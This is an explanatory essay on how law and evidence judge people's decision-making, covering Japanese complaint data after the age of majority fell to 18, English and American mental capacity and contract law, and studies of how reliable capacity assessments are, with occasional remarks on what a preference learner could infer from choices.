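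| Fiscal year, from April | Complaints from 18- and 19-year-olds |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 8,362 |
| 2018 | 8,113 |
| 2019 | 10,449 |
| 2020 | 11,387 |
| 2021 | 8,536 |
| **2022 (reform)** | **9,907** |
| 2023 | more than 9,900 |
| 2024 | 9,242 |
| 2025 | 10,250 |

Complaints from eighteen- and nineteen-year-olds rose by 16 per cent in the first year of the reform, but they had been higher in 2019 and 2020, when people of this age could still cancel their contracts. The figure for 2025 looks less alarming next to the total for all ages, which passed one million that year for the first time in eighteen years (Akinai, 2026, *The Whole Picture of Consumer Trouble*). This age group made about 1.0 per cent of all complaints both in 2021, the last year under the old law, and in 2025.

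### The hair-removal salons

Most of the first year's rise came from complaints about Japanese hair-removal salons. These salons often sell long courses of treatment on instalment plans, and some customers were still being billed after their salon went bankrupt. Complaints about the salons from eighteen- and nineteen-year-olds rose from 203 in 2021 to 1,222 in 2022, which accounts for 74 per cent of the total rise of 1,371. Some of these complaints were about high-pressure selling rather than bankruptcy, so failed salons account for at most 74 per cent of the rise.

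People who had long been adults had the same trouble. Slides by the National Consumer Affairs Center, *The Current State of Consumer Trouble in the Teens and Twenties* (2023), compare April to December 2022 with the same months of 2021. Salon complaints grew by a factor of 7.4 among eighteen- and nineteen-year-olds. Among the two older groups, which the reform did not affect, they grew by a factor of 6.4 for people in their twenties and 6.6 for people aged thirty and over.

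Over the full year, a comparison with people in their twenties also shows what happened to other kinds of complaint.

| Complaints about | Age 18–19, 2021 | Age 18–19, 2022 | Change | Twenties, 2021 | Twenties, 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair-removal salons | 203 | 1,222 | +502% | 2,683 | 11,888 | +343% |
| Everything else | 8,333 | 8,685 | +4% | 77,508 | 73,553 | −5% |
| of which side jobs | 293 | 371 | +27% | 4,960 | 3,659 | −26% |
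| of which medical services | 87 | 240 | +176% | 1,224 | 1,408 | +15% |
| of which financial consulting | 38 | 98 | +158% | 1,081 | 1,286 | +19% |

If the younger group's other complaints had fallen by 5 per cent in 2022, as they did for people in their twenties, there would have been about 780 fewer of them. The gap of nine percentage points between the two groups could easily be ordinary variation rather than an effect of the reform, because the younger group's numbers vary a great deal from year to year. Between 2020 and 2021, with no change in the law, its complaints fell by 25 per cent, while those of people in their twenties fell by only about 9 per cent.

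The types of complaint that grew are more suggestive. Complaints about side jobs, which often require the worker to buy an expensive "support plan" first, rose among eighteen- and nineteen-year-olds and fell among people in their twenties. The medical services category often means cosmetic treatment, which clinics can also sell in expensive packages. Cancelling such a large sale would hurt the seller, who therefore benefits most when the customer has just lost the right to cancel.

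The average sum at stake in complaints from this age group also rose by 35 per cent, from ¥174,451 in 2021 to ¥235,958 in 2022. In Tokyo the average rose from the ¥100,000s to the ¥200,000s in 2022 and had stayed there up to September 2025, according to the Tokyo consumer centre's *Overview of Young People's Consumer Complaints*. The centre attributes the rise to the reform, saying that eighteen-year-olds can now easily sign large contracts on credit. This is probably at least partly right, though expensive salon courses must have raised the average too.

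In one of the National Consumer Affairs Center's examples, a male student in his teens went to a salon to try beard removal for a few hundred yen. The staff told him an unlimited plan was available only that day. He said he wanted to think about it at home and was worried about paying, but they kept pushing, and he was too frightened to leave. An employee filled in the credit form with a guess at his income. The student's visit was decent evidence that he wanted a cheap trial, but his signature on the plan was mostly evidence that he wanted to get out of the salon.

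### Eighteen or twenty?

If sellers target new adults, complaints should jump at the age when the right to cancel disappears. Gifu's booklet, which breaks down young people's complaints by year of age, reports that eighteen-year-olds complain more than sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds. It attributes this mainly to rogue traders, who target new adults because they can sign contracts alone and can no longer cancel them as minors.

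Complaints still peak at twenty, which is a problem for this explanation. In *Consumer Education for Young People*, Nara Prefecture's consumer centre recalls that under the old law rogue traders caught many people just after they turned twenty, and that there were fears of more victims from eighteen once the age of majority was lowered to that age. About four years after the reform, the centre sees no great change among eighteen- and nineteen-year-olds.

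Perhaps some sellers have kept their old habits, but a simpler explanation is that people make more contracts at twenty than at eighteen. Rented flats are among the most common subjects of complaint for people in their twenties, and few seventeen-year-olds rent one. Immaturity alone is an even weaker explanation, because twenty-year-olds complain more than eighteen-year-olds despite presumably being a little wiser.

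The way people bought the things they complained about gives better signs of targeting. In Tokyo in the six months to September 2025, multi-level marketing, in which buyers earn money by recruiting other buyers, accounted for 0.2 per cent of complaints from people under 20, 2.2 per cent at ages 20 to 24 and 0.8 per cent at ages 25 to 29. The share rises at 20 partly because many complaints about under-20s concern children's spending on online games. The later fall is harder to explain that way, and is consistent with recruiters targeting people in their first years of adulthood.

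Some sellers also seem to know that they have to keep young customers from consulting their parents. The National Consumer Affairs Center warns young people about salesmen who tell them that their parents would only object, or that it is better to decide for themselves. Since June 2023, a customer who asked to consult a parent may be able to cancel if the seller obstructed this and kept selling. This restores a little of the protection Japan removed, but the new right depends on the seller's conduct rather than the buyer's age. The seller's conduct is also more useful to a preference learner, because a signature is weaker evidence of what a customer of any age wants if the seller stopped them from consulting a parent.

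### What the complaints leave out

None of these figures shows how often young people make bad contracts, because nobody has counted the good ones. Eighteen-year-olds who can sign alone probably sign more contracts than minors do. If they signed twice as many but complained about half as large a share of them, the number of complaints would stay the same.

The reform may also have changed who complains. A nineteen-year-old with a right to cancel could sometimes settle the matter by telling the seller his age. Without that right, he needs a consumer centre's help more, though it can do less for him. In 2022 the National Consumer Affairs Center also ran TikTok advertisements aimed at people aged 13 to 24, which appeared about 3.7 million times, and some viewers may have complained only because they had learned where to do it. The 2022 count also includes complaints about contracts signed before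 the law changed.

A complaint is also a poor sign that someone chose badly. One student in the Center's examples answered an advertisement for easy work, heard the price of the support plan and turned it down. The company then demanded about ¥20,000 for a digital text it had already sent her, and she asked for advice. Her refusal was sensible, but she is counted with people who signed. A customer of a bankrupt salon may have wanted the treatment she paid for, and may still want it. The figures also leave out nineteen-year-olds who regret their contracts but believe nothing can be done and pay every instalment on time.

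## How does the law decide that an adult lacks mental capacity?

The law presumes that adults can make their own decisions. Anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise, usually by showing that the person lacks mental capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself. England and Wales have one of the most carefully worked-out tests of capacity, in the Mental Capacity Act 2005. The Act covers decisions about care, medical treatment and money. Separate, older rules govern contracts, so a person who lacks capacity under the Act may still be liable on a contract he did not understand.

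The Act began as an attempt to fill a gap in the law. According to *Mental Incapacity*, the Law Commission's web page for the project, a 1989 case called *Re F* highlighted that nobody in England, not even a judge, had the power to make a medical decision for an adult who could not make it himself. The House of Lords, then the highest court, responded by letting doctors treat such patients in their best interests, but this left each doctor to decide who was incapable. The Law Commission's first consultation paper, *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making* (1991), warned that nobody might ever question the doctor's view unless the patient actively objected.

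### Why the Law Commission chose a functional test

Status tests were the easiest to apply, and English law already had several. Baroness Hale, who had worked on the project as a Law Commissioner, described one in the House of Lords case *R v C* (2009). An Act of 1956 made it a crime for a man to have sex outside marriage with any woman who had a severe impairment of intelligence. The rule denied a sex life to those of these women who could make a genuine choice about their partners, and it did not cover women left unable to choose by other mental disorders.

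The Commission rejected outcome tests in its final report of 1995 because such a test "penalises individuality and demands conformity". Doctors may already have been using one. According to *what is mental capacity* (2011), a post on the blog The Small Places, many people who answered the Commission's consultation felt that doctors treated patients as incapable if they refused the recommended treatment.

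A functional test had the most support in the consultation, and most existing English tests already worked that way. It also suited people whose abilities were partial or fluctuated. The 1991 paper observes that hardly anyone except a comatose patient is incapable of every decision.

The Commission still considered diagnoses and odd decisions useful as signs that someone's capacity needed a closer look. Both make incapacity more likely but don't prove it. A preference learner could treat them the same way. This would be easier for a learner than for a court, because a learner can give a choice slightly less weight, while a court has to find the person either capable or incapable of making it.

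The Commission also required that the person be able to use the information, not only understand it, because some people understand a decision and still cannot act on what they know. Its examples were a person with anorexia who always decides not to eat, and a person whose disability leaves them unable to stand up to someone with a stronger will.

### The test in the 2005 Act

The Act's opening principles presume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that he lacks it. They also forbid treating him as unable to decide merely because his decision is unwise, or before all practicable steps to help him have failed.

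A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain leaves him unable to make the decision when it has to be made. He cannot make the decision if he is missing any one of four abilities:

- to understand the relevant information
- to retain it
- to use or weigh it as part of making the decision
- to communicate the decision, by any means

According to *Mental capacity*, a patient has to retain information only long enough to reach a decision, and does not need to recall it in detail later. A patient who cannot speak may be able to communicate by sign language or by blinking.

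Most disputes are about whether the person can use or weigh information. *Taking capacity seriously?* (Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues, 2019) examines 40 published disputes from the first ten years of the Court of Protection, the specialist court that applies the Act. When judges found that someone lacked capacity and said which ability was missing, they cited the inability to use or weigh information in all but two cases.

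In *Re C* (1994), decided before the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a man with chronic schizophrenia developed gangrene in his leg while he was a patient in a high-security hospital. He refused an amputation, saying he would rather "die with two feet than live with one". He also had a delusion that he was a world-class surgeon. The judge still found that he had capacity, because he had taken in the information, believed it in his own way and weighed it. The surgeons therefore could not operate without his consent.

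The patient in *NHS Trust v T* (2004) also knew that she might die if she refused treatment, in her case a blood transfusion. But she believed that her own blood was evil, that it would contaminate any healthy blood the doctors gave her, and that having more evil blood would make her more likely to do evil. The judge found that she could not use or weigh what she knew. Her refusal was good evidence that she wanted to avoid doing evil, but poor evidence that she would rather die than have an ordinary transfusion, because she did not believe anyone was offering her one.

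The required impairment of mind or brain can be any of a wide range of conditions, such as being knocked unconscious in an accident, and does not have to fit a psychiatric diagnosis. The Commission found the arguments for and against this requirement finely balanced. It kept the requirement so that the test would not catch large numbers of people who simply make unusual decisions.

The impairment must also be the reason the person cannot decide. In one case, a woman known as PC, who had a learning disability, wanted to live with her husband after he had served a prison sentence for sexual offences. The trial judge asked whether she could decide about this particular marriage, and concluded that she could not. 39 Essex Chambers' *PC & NC v City of York Council* quotes him as saying that the decision "does not admit of only one answer". The Court of Appeal overturned his ruling in 2013 because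 her disability had to cause her inability to decide, not just accompany it or be connected with it. Many women without a learning disability also stay with dangerous men. The court added that assessors should first ask whether the person can make the decision and, if not, whether an impairment is the reason.

### Selling a house

Suppose Arthur, an 82-year-old widower with Alzheimer's disease, wants to sell his house to his neighbour for £250,000. An estate agent has valued it at £400,000. Arthur's daughter thinks he no longer knows what he is doing and asks a social worker to assess him.

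The social worker has to presume that Arthur can decide. She then works out what he needs to know. She could sensibly require him to know that the house will stop being his, that he could probably get £150,000 more from someone else, that he will need another place to live, and that he is free not to sell. He doesn't need to understand the legal paperwork. But English courts have long expected more understanding where more is at stake, and the 1991 paper notes that they set a high standard for someone disposing of his only valuable asset.

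Next she has to help him decide. If Arthur is clearest in the mornings, she should visit then and bring the two prices in large print. If he does not follow, she should explain again in simpler words, and come back another day in case he was having a bad one. Ruck Keene and colleagues found that judges had considered this kind of help in only 23 of the 40 disputes.

What Arthur says to her might point in several directions.

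| What Arthur says or does | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| He thinks the neighbour will be his tenant | He cannot understand the sale |
| He follows each explanation, but has always forgotten the first price by the time he hears the second | He cannot retain the information |
| He can repeat both prices, but believes his late wife has ordered the sale and that nothing else can matter | He cannot use or weigh the information |
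| He says he knows he could get more, but the neighbour nursed his wife for years and he is moving in with his sister | He can make the decision |

In the last row, Arthur has capacity even if his daughter is right that he will regret the sale. In the first three rows, she still has to show that his Alzheimer's is the cause. That should be easy if he keeps forgetting prices. It would be harder if he understood everything but agreed to sell because the neighbour had been shouting at him for weeks, since frightened people without dementia also give in to bullies. He lacks capacity only if dementia leaves him unable to resist. Otherwise, his daughter would have to rely on other law, such as the rules on undue influence, which can undo agreements made under improper pressure.

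A man who is bullied into selling may pass the test for mental capacity, even though his agreement reveals almost nothing about whether he wants to sell. A man who keeps forgetting the prices may fail it, but if he has said steadily for a year that he wants to live with his sister, that may reveal more about what he wants.

The low price also raises the question of whether an assessor may count an unwise decision as evidence of incapacity. The Act rules out only a finding based "merely" on the decision being unwise. In *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (39 Essex Chambers), a 2015 case about a woman who refused life-saving dialysis, the judge went further and held that the outcome of a decision is not relevant to capacity.

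In *Is the Wisdom of a Person's Decision Relevant to Their Capacity* (2020), Boyle argues that this was a mistake. He cites older appeal rulings that nobody has overruled, such as *Re T* (1992), in which Lord Donaldson held that a choice most adults would not make may "tip the balance" where there are already other reasons to doubt someone's capacity. Boyle seems right as a matter of evidence. If people who cannot grasp prices sell far below value more often than people who can, a sale at £250,000 makes it somewhat more likely that Arthur cannot grasp them. But an assessor who dislikes the sale may treat the price as proof that Arthur failed to weigh it, which would in effect bring back the outcome test.

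### Where status still counts

The man in *Re C* could refuse to have his leg amputated, but he had much less power to refuse drugs for his schizophrenia. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can treat most detained patients for their mental disorder without their consent. A few treatments have extra safeguards. In 1991, the Law Commission wrote that doctors needed either the patient's informed consent or a second medical opinion to continue medication beyond three months. A detained patient can therefore be treated against his will even if he understands the treatment as well as any adult.

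*Mental capacity* describes this as a status test, with mental illness as the status. That is mostly fair, although a diagnosis alone does not justify detention. The UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) lists the minimum conditions for detention under European human rights law. Outside emergencies, objective medical evidence must show a mental disorder, the disorder must be serious enough to warrant compulsory confinement, and it must persist throughout the confinement. None of these conditions requires the patient to be unable to decide about treatment.

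Guardianship has a similar history. Bartlett, in *Re-thinking the Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2022), explains that under an English Act of 1959 a person could have a guardian because of a mental disorder, even one that did not affect his capacity. The guardian had the powers of a father over a fourteen-year-old child. In 1983 Parliament limited these powers to matters such as where the person should live and whether he had to attend for treatment.

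A court order can also turn a functional finding into a status. Before the 2005 Act, the old Court of Protection took over people's property only if they could not manage it. Once it had, a patient could not validly make any transaction affecting his property, except a will, even if he had the capacity for that transaction. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts still has a similar rule for Americans whose property is under guardianship because a court has found them mentally ill. They cannot take on contractual duties, however well they understand a particular purchase. A learner that ignored everything a person under guardianship bought would discard much the same kind of evidence as one that ignored every teenager's choices.

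### What the buyer knew

If the neighbour had noticed nothing wrong, Arthur's daughter could not undo the sale by proving that he lacked capacity under the 2005 Act. Bartlett explains that the Act leaves the enforcement of contracts to ordinary contract law, which in England binds an incapable person to his agreement unless the other side knew of the incapacity.

The rule goes back to *Imperial Loan Company v Stone* (1892). Stone had signed a promissory note to guarantee a loan. The jury found that he had been insane at the time but could not agree whether the lender's agent had known it. The Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, because Stone had to prove both points to avoid liability.

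It is less clear how much the other party must know. The 1991 paper states the rule in two ways in one paragraph. In one version, the contract binds if the other party reasonably believed the person had capacity, and in the other, it binds unless the other party knew he lacked it. A neighbour who ignored obvious signs of confusion could not enforce the contract under the first version but might be able to under the second.

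*Hart v O'Connor*, the 1985 case about the farmer of unsound mind, settled whether a sale could be set aside for an unfair price when the buyer did not know that the seller lacked capacity. McKendrick explains that a New Zealand court had decided in 1980 that it could. The Privy Council disagreed, and since the conduct of Hart, the buyer, had been "above reproach", the sale stood. Because O'Connor was selling as trustee of his father's estate and farmed the land in partnership with his brothers, the sale would have been weak evidence of what he wanted for himself even if he had been well.

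This makes the English rule look more like a test of the buyer's honesty than of the seller's mind. The 1991 paper similarly suggests that the rule may really be one against taking unfair advantage. Minors do not have to prove that the adult knew their age. McKendrick attributes such differences to historical accident.

American law is more generous to people who cannot understand a contract. The two grounds open to the woman with dementia who signed the truck loan both come from section 15 of the Restatement. Lawyers call the first, inability to understand, the cognitive limb, and it usually applies even if the other side suspected nothing. The second, inability to act reasonably, is the volitional limb, and it applies only if the other side had reason to know of the condition. The rules probably differ because compulsion is harder to prove than confusion, and easier to claim once a deal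 has gone badly.

Arthur's sale would come out differently under each set of rules, assuming that his Alzheimer's caused the problem.

| Arthur's state and the buyer's knowledge | Capacity under the 2005 Act | English contract law | Restatement, section 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He could not understand the sale, and the buyer had no reason to suspect it | No | The sale binds | He can cancel, unless the terms were fair and undoing the sale would be unjust |
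| He could not understand the sale, and the buyer knew it | No | He can cancel | He can cancel |
| He understood but could not act on what he knew, and the buyer had no reason to suspect it | No | The sale binds | The sale binds |
| He understood but could not act on what he knew, and the buyer knew it | No | The sale probably binds, because the test asks about understanding | He can cancel |

As with O'Connor's sale, the buyer's knowledge does not affect the evidential weight of Arthur's signature. But a learner that copied either set of contract rules would trust the signature more if the buyer was unobservant.

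### Grace Ortelere's pension

The best-known American case on the volitional limb is *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board* (1969), from New York's highest court. In 1958 Grace Ortelere, a New York City schoolteacher, chose a pension option that would pay her husband whatever remained of her pension reserve when she died. She had a breakdown in 1964, after about forty years of teaching, and he gave up his job as an electrician to look after her. In February 1965, aged sixty and still under psychiatric treatment, she switched to an option that paid her about $450 a month instead of $375 but left him nothing. She died less than two months later.

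Ortelere had understood the choice. Three days before making it, she had written to the retirement board with eight specific questions about her options, which showed a good grasp of the system. Under the traditional cognitive test, her choice would have stood. But her psychiatrist testified that people with her illness could not make rational decisions of any kind. Drawing on a draft of what became section 15, the court ordered a new trial that could take this testimony into account. It stressed that the board knew, or should have known, about her condition, because she had been on leave for mental illness.

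Two judges dissented, thinking the choice reasonable because neither husband nor wife was working and the couple needed the money. Her early death makes the choice look worse than it did at the time. If she had lived another twenty years, the higher payments would have brought in an extra $18,000.

The case is hard because what Ortelere did fits both accounts. Her choice in 1958, when she was well, is some evidence that she wanted to provide for her husband. But a healthy woman with the same wish might also have taken the larger pension in 1965, after the household had lost both its wages. Her eight questions show what she understood, but not why she chose as she did. A preference learner with a complete record of her pension choices would face the same difficulty as the judges, but without evidence from a psychiatrist.

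### The disability convention

Capacity testing itself has also been criticised. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the United Kingdom ratified in 2009, requires states to recognise that disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others". In 2014 the committee of experts that monitors the convention interpreted this requirement in its General Comment 1, rejecting functional tests as well as status and outcome tests.

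Ruck Keene and colleagues quote two of the committee's arguments. One is that mental capacity is not an objective fact about a person, because it is "contingent on social and political contexts", as are the professions that assess it. The other is that a functional test assumes an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind, and anyone who fails it loses a basic right. The committee wants states to stop appointing people to decide for disabled adults, and instead support those adults to decide for themselves. 39 Essex Chambers' *CPRD and MCA Compatibility Consultation* (2014), a discussion paper by barristers, notes that the committee did not name the 2005 Act but clearly had laws like it in mind.

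On the committee's view, Arthur should have all the help he wants with the sale, but failing a test of his understanding is not a reason for the law to take the decision away from him.

In *Achieving CRPD Compliance*, a report to the UK Ministry of Justice, Martin, Michalowski and colleagues (2014) defended functional tests by comparing them with hiring rules. An employer who advertises a post for men only is discriminating directly, which is nearly always unlawful. An employer who requires applicants to be over six feet tall will turn away more women than men, but may set that requirement if the job needs height. The bar exam also keeps disproportionately many people with learning disabilities out of the legal profession, and Martin and colleagues thought it would be absurd to read the convention as banning it. A functional test that applied to everyone could be lawful on the same grounds,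 even if disabled people failed it more often.

Under the 2005 Act, if two people are equally unable to weigh an offer for their house, only the one with an impairment of the mind or brain can lose the right to decide. Martin and colleagues concluded that this requirement breaks the convention and that Parliament should delete it. They also wanted decisions made on someone's behalf to follow that person's known wishes unless there was good reason not to.

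Deleting the requirement would deal with the discrimination, but anyone too infatuated or grief-stricken to weigh a decision could then lose the right to make it, which the Law Commission wanted to avoid. The change may be fairer than the present law, but it would give assessors power over far more people.

The comparison with the bar exam also does little to answer the committee's complaint about rights. Someone who fails the exam cannot practise law, but he can still sell his house and choose where to live. Ruck Keene and colleagues have a better reply. They argue that a finding of incapacity can simply recognise that someone cannot make his own decision, and that whether the law respects his rights depends on what happens next. This is convincing for an unconscious patient, since no amount of support will help her choose, but less convincing for Arthur, who has made a choice and wants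 other people to respect it.

In one way, English contract law is closer to the committee's position than the 2005 Act is. Under *Hart v O'Connor*, a man who lacks mental capacity but appears to have it has the same power to sell his land as anyone else, whether or not he understands the sale.

### Support in place of incapacity

Most law reformers in English-speaking countries have kept a test of capacity. Boyle cites a review by Then and colleagues, which found that every law reform body there that had considered the committee's reading had declined to adopt it. The Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC) took a middle course, proposing to keep a test of decision-making ability but to take account of the support available. Under this proposal, Arthur would count as able to decide if he could follow the sale with a patient friend beside him.

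In England, reform has been slow. In *A gilded cage is a cage no less* (2015), published by the barristers' chambers 5SAH, Denzil Lush, then the senior judge of the Court of Protection, called the 2005 Act incompatible with the convention. He expected a review within five or ten years, probably leading to a new statute based on the convention. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court still treated the Act's test as current law.

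Parliament has abolished mental incapacity entirely in one area, voting. Under the old common law, a polling official could turn away a voter who seemed unable to tell the candidates apart. The *Electoral Administration Act 2006* removed any rule barring people from voting because of their mental state, according to its official notes. This was easier than abolishing incapacity in contracts would be, because a confused person does not risk losing his house by voting.

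Ireland has gone further towards helping people make their own decisions. Its 2015 Act, which came into operation in April 2023, ended the system of making adults wards of court. An Irish adult can now appoint an assistant to help him understand a decision, or a co-decision-maker to make it jointly with him. But the Act still uses a functional test, and a court can appoint a representative for someone who cannot decide even with help.

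Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 came closer to what the committee wants. Both countries recognised the full legal capacity of disabled adults, stopped courts from placing them under guardianship, and made formal supporters available instead. But Peru kept restrictions on the legal capacity of spendthrifts, habitual drunkards and drug addicts.

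## How well do capacity judgments track the ability to choose?

The case for keeping a functional test depends on assessors being able to use it to identify people who cannot decide. This is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of who can. Researchers have therefore relied on indirect evidence, such as how many patients with a given diagnosis fail tests of the relevant abilities and how often two assessors reach the same verdict on the same person.

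### Does a diagnosis predict incapacity?

In the best-known study of this question, *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) tested patients in three American cities who were recently hospitalized with schizophrenia, major depression or heart disease. They also tested healthy people of similar age, sex, race and social background.

To test understanding, the researchers told all participants about a disorder and its treatments and asked them to explain the information in their own words. To test reasoning, they asked participants to choose a treatment for an imaginary patient, give their reasons and solve some short problems. They also tested the patients' appreciation, meaning whether they accepted that they had their documented symptoms and that treatment might help.

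| Group | Number | Impaired understanding | Impaired reasoning | Impaired appreciation | Adequate on every test taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 75 | 28.0% | 24.0% | 22.6% | 48.1% |
| Major depression | 92 | 5.4% | 7.6% | 11.9% | 76.1% |
| Heart disease | 82 | 7.3% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 87.8% |
| Healthy people | 249 | 2.4% | 2.0% | not tested | 96.0% |

"Impaired" here means an unusually low score. Grisso and Appelbaum set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so that fewer than 5 per cent of any healthy group would fall below them, and they warn against reading a low score as legal incapacity.

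Suppose a hospital treated everyone with schizophrenia or major depression as unable to decide about treatment. If these tests are the standard, it would be wrong about roughly 106 of the 167 psychiatric patients, who did adequately on every test. If it presumed that all 167 could decide, it would be wrong about 61. The difference comes from depression, where presuming incapacity leads to about 70 errors and presuming capacity to about 22. For schizophrenia, the two policies are almost equally bad, with about 36 errors for the first and 39 for the second.

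The true rates of impairment are probably higher, because some doctors asked the researchers not to approach their most disturbed patients. If those patients were included, the status rule might do slightly better for schizophrenia than the presumption, but it would still wrongly exclude a great many people.

A diagnosis of schizophrenia is still informative. About 52 per cent of these patients were impaired on at least one test, compared with 4 per cent of the healthy people, who took one test fewer. This supports the Law Commission's view that a diagnosis is a reason to look more closely.

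How well patients understand a decision also depends a lot on how someone explains it. When the researchers gave all the information at once, the patients with schizophrenia scored an average of 4.7 out of 10 for understanding, and the healthy people matched with them scored 6.1. When the researchers went through it again one paragraph at a time, the patients' average rose to 6.2, about the same as the healthy people's after one hearing.

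Patients who reasoned badly usually still made a choice. Only 2.7 per cent of those with schizophrenia failed to name a treatment for the imaginary patient, compared with 12.2 per cent of their healthy counterparts.

### Who fails depends on the test

The three MacArthur tests classified similar shares of patients as impaired, but not the same patients. *Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, which analyses groups of the same sizes and diagnoses, found that no test was simply a stricter version of another. A patient might understand a drug's effects and still believe that the doctors meant to harm him with it. A court that asked only about understanding would let him decide, while one that also asked about appreciation might not.

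Later reviews have found widely varying rates of incapacity. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (Okai, Owen and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 37 papers and found a median rate of 29 per cent. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) found average rates of 45 per cent in psychiatric settings and 34 per cent in medical ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. If these figures are right, a rule that covered only psychiatric patients would miss many people on medical wards who lack capacity.

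The most recent of these reviews, *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024), reports rates between 10 and 87 per cent. Some of this spread reflects real differences between patients. People admitted against their will fail more often than voluntary patients, and failure is more common early in a hospital stay than later.

The choice of pass mark matters at least as much. Researchers assessing 215 psychiatric inpatients in Ireland classed 1.9 per cent as incapable when they used a very low cut-off score on a structured interview, and 34.9 per cent when they applied Irish legal criteria. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* describes a similar problem with consent to research. Of the 37 people with Alzheimer's disease, 31 failed at least one part of the test when thresholds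 were based on healthy people's scores, but only 23 did when thresholds were based on expert judgment.

The same person can also be judged able to make one decision and unable to make another. In *Unwell in hospital but not incapable*, Spencer, Gergel and colleagues (2018) assessed 84 inpatients with schizophrenia and related illnesses, three-quarters of them detained under mental health law. They judged about 31 per cent able to decide about their own admission and treatment, and 51 per cent able to decide whether to give blood or saliva to a research project that would not benefit them.

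Of the 80 patients with a verdict on both decisions, 18 could decide only about research and three only about treatment. A single label for each patient would have been wrong about one of the two decisions for 21 of them, or about a quarter. Two of the three who could decide only about treatment had disordered thinking that prevented them from taking in the new information about the research, but they already knew enough about their treatment to decide on it.

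Symptoms may be a better guide to capacity than diagnoses, but still not a good one. *Increasing participation of people with thought disorder in clinical research* (2026) warns researchers against assuming incapacity from any single symptom, including disordered thinking. It finds that poor short-term memory is a stronger predictor of incapacity, and notes that researchers can often help with memory problems.

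### Do assessors agree?

If capacity is a real property of a person making a decision, two competent assessors should usually reach the same verdict. *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease* (Marson and colleagues, 1997) reports a study in which five experienced physicians watched videotaped interviews of 45 older people, 16 of them healthy and 29 with mild Alzheimer's disease. The physicians judged separately whether each person could consent to treatment. Agreement was 98 per cent for the healthy people but only 56 per cent for the patients.

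A raw percentage can be misleading, because assessors would sometimes agree by luck. Researchers therefore usually report a statistic called kappa, which is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the assessors achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each see the same 100 patients and each finds 90 of them capable. If each had picked 90 at random, they would still agree about 82 patients on average, calling 81 capable and one incapable. If they actually agree about 91, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between the level expected by chance and perfect agreement.

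The five physicians agreed with one another about the patients with mild Alzheimer's disease barely more than they would have by chance (kappa 0.14). Practising psychiatrists have done about as badly when judging written case descriptions, where their agreement with an expert had a kappa of 0.17 for one case and 0.12 for another.

Other assessors have agreed with each other far more closely. Two interviewers separately assessed 55 psychiatric patients, one to seven days apart, using a structured interview called the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. Their judgments of capacity agreed with a kappa of 0.82, even though some patients may have changed between interviews. Spencer and colleagues found a kappa of 0.8 using a similar tool for decisions about research.

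Marson's five physicians disagreed even though they watched a standard interview and saw exactly the same answers, so a structured interview is not enough to produce agreement. They must have differed over how good an answer had to be. The MacArthur tool does not settle that either, since *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* points out that its manual sets no pass mark. The interviewers who agreed so well probably did so partly because they belonged to one research team and shared a view of what counted as good enough.

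The patients also differed. People with mild Alzheimer's disease are often near the threshold for capacity, where assessors are most likely to disagree, while many people on a psychiatric ward are clearly above or below it. Marson's study was small, so its exact kappa deserves little weight. But it tested the cases in which families and courts are most likely to need a capacity judgment, and those judgments seem to have depended heavily on which doctor made them.

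High agreement does not prove that assessors are right, either, because a prejudice shared by two assessors would raise their kappa. Marcó-García and colleagues report two studies in which assessors found Black patients capable less often than white patients. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for diagnosis, self-harm and substance misuse, but the reviewers thought bias among assessors still needed investigation.

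Ordinary wards also assess capacity less carefully than research teams do. At one London hospital service, staff recorded a capacity assessment for only about a third of 696 acute psychiatric admissions, according to *Managing Dual Diagnosis Patients and the Importance of Assessing Capacity* (2025). Elsewhere, senior nurses thought that about a fifth of patients on medical and psychiatric wards lacked capacity, well below the rates Lepping and colleagues found. A patient with no finding of incapacity on his record may therefore never have been assessed.

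### Does the outcome return unannounced?

In *Proof of Mental Incompetency and the Unexpressed Major Premise* (1944), the legal scholar Milton Green argued that American courts recited a test of understanding but were in practice guided by the fairness of the bargain. He thought they tended to find incapacity when the terms were unfair and capacity when they were fair.

Modern judges applying a functional statute do not simply choose the safest outcome. Ruck Keene and colleagues examined 40 English disputes, and judges found that the person had capacity in 13 and had it for some decisions but not others in five. But published cases may show the system at its most careful. Ruck Keene and colleagues also describe Alison Douglass's study of 94 unreported cases in New Zealand, which also uses functional tests. Only one case ended in a final decision that the person had capacity, though many disputes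 may have settled before a final decision.

Judgments about the outcome can also affect capacity assessments through the idea of insight, meaning a patient's recognition that he is ill. In Spencer's study, lack of insight was by far the strongest predictor of being unable to decide about treatment, but it was much more weakly linked to being unable to decide about research. The link with treatment may be proper, because a patient who is sure he is well cannot easily weigh the benefits of a drug for his illness. But the same link would appear if assessors counted disagreement with the doctor as a failure of reasoning. The research decision did not require patients to agree with their doctors, and far more patients were judged able to make it.

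Clinicians also tend to question a patient's capacity only when he refuses treatment. Grisso and Appelbaum cite a study in which about 7 per cent of psychiatric inpatients refused, whereas 52 per cent of their own patients with schizophrenia were impaired on at least one test. Most impaired patients must therefore have been agreeing to treatment, often without anyone checking whether they could decide. The hospital records available to a preference learner would contain many doubts about refusals and very few about consents, although the consents might be just as poorly reasoned.

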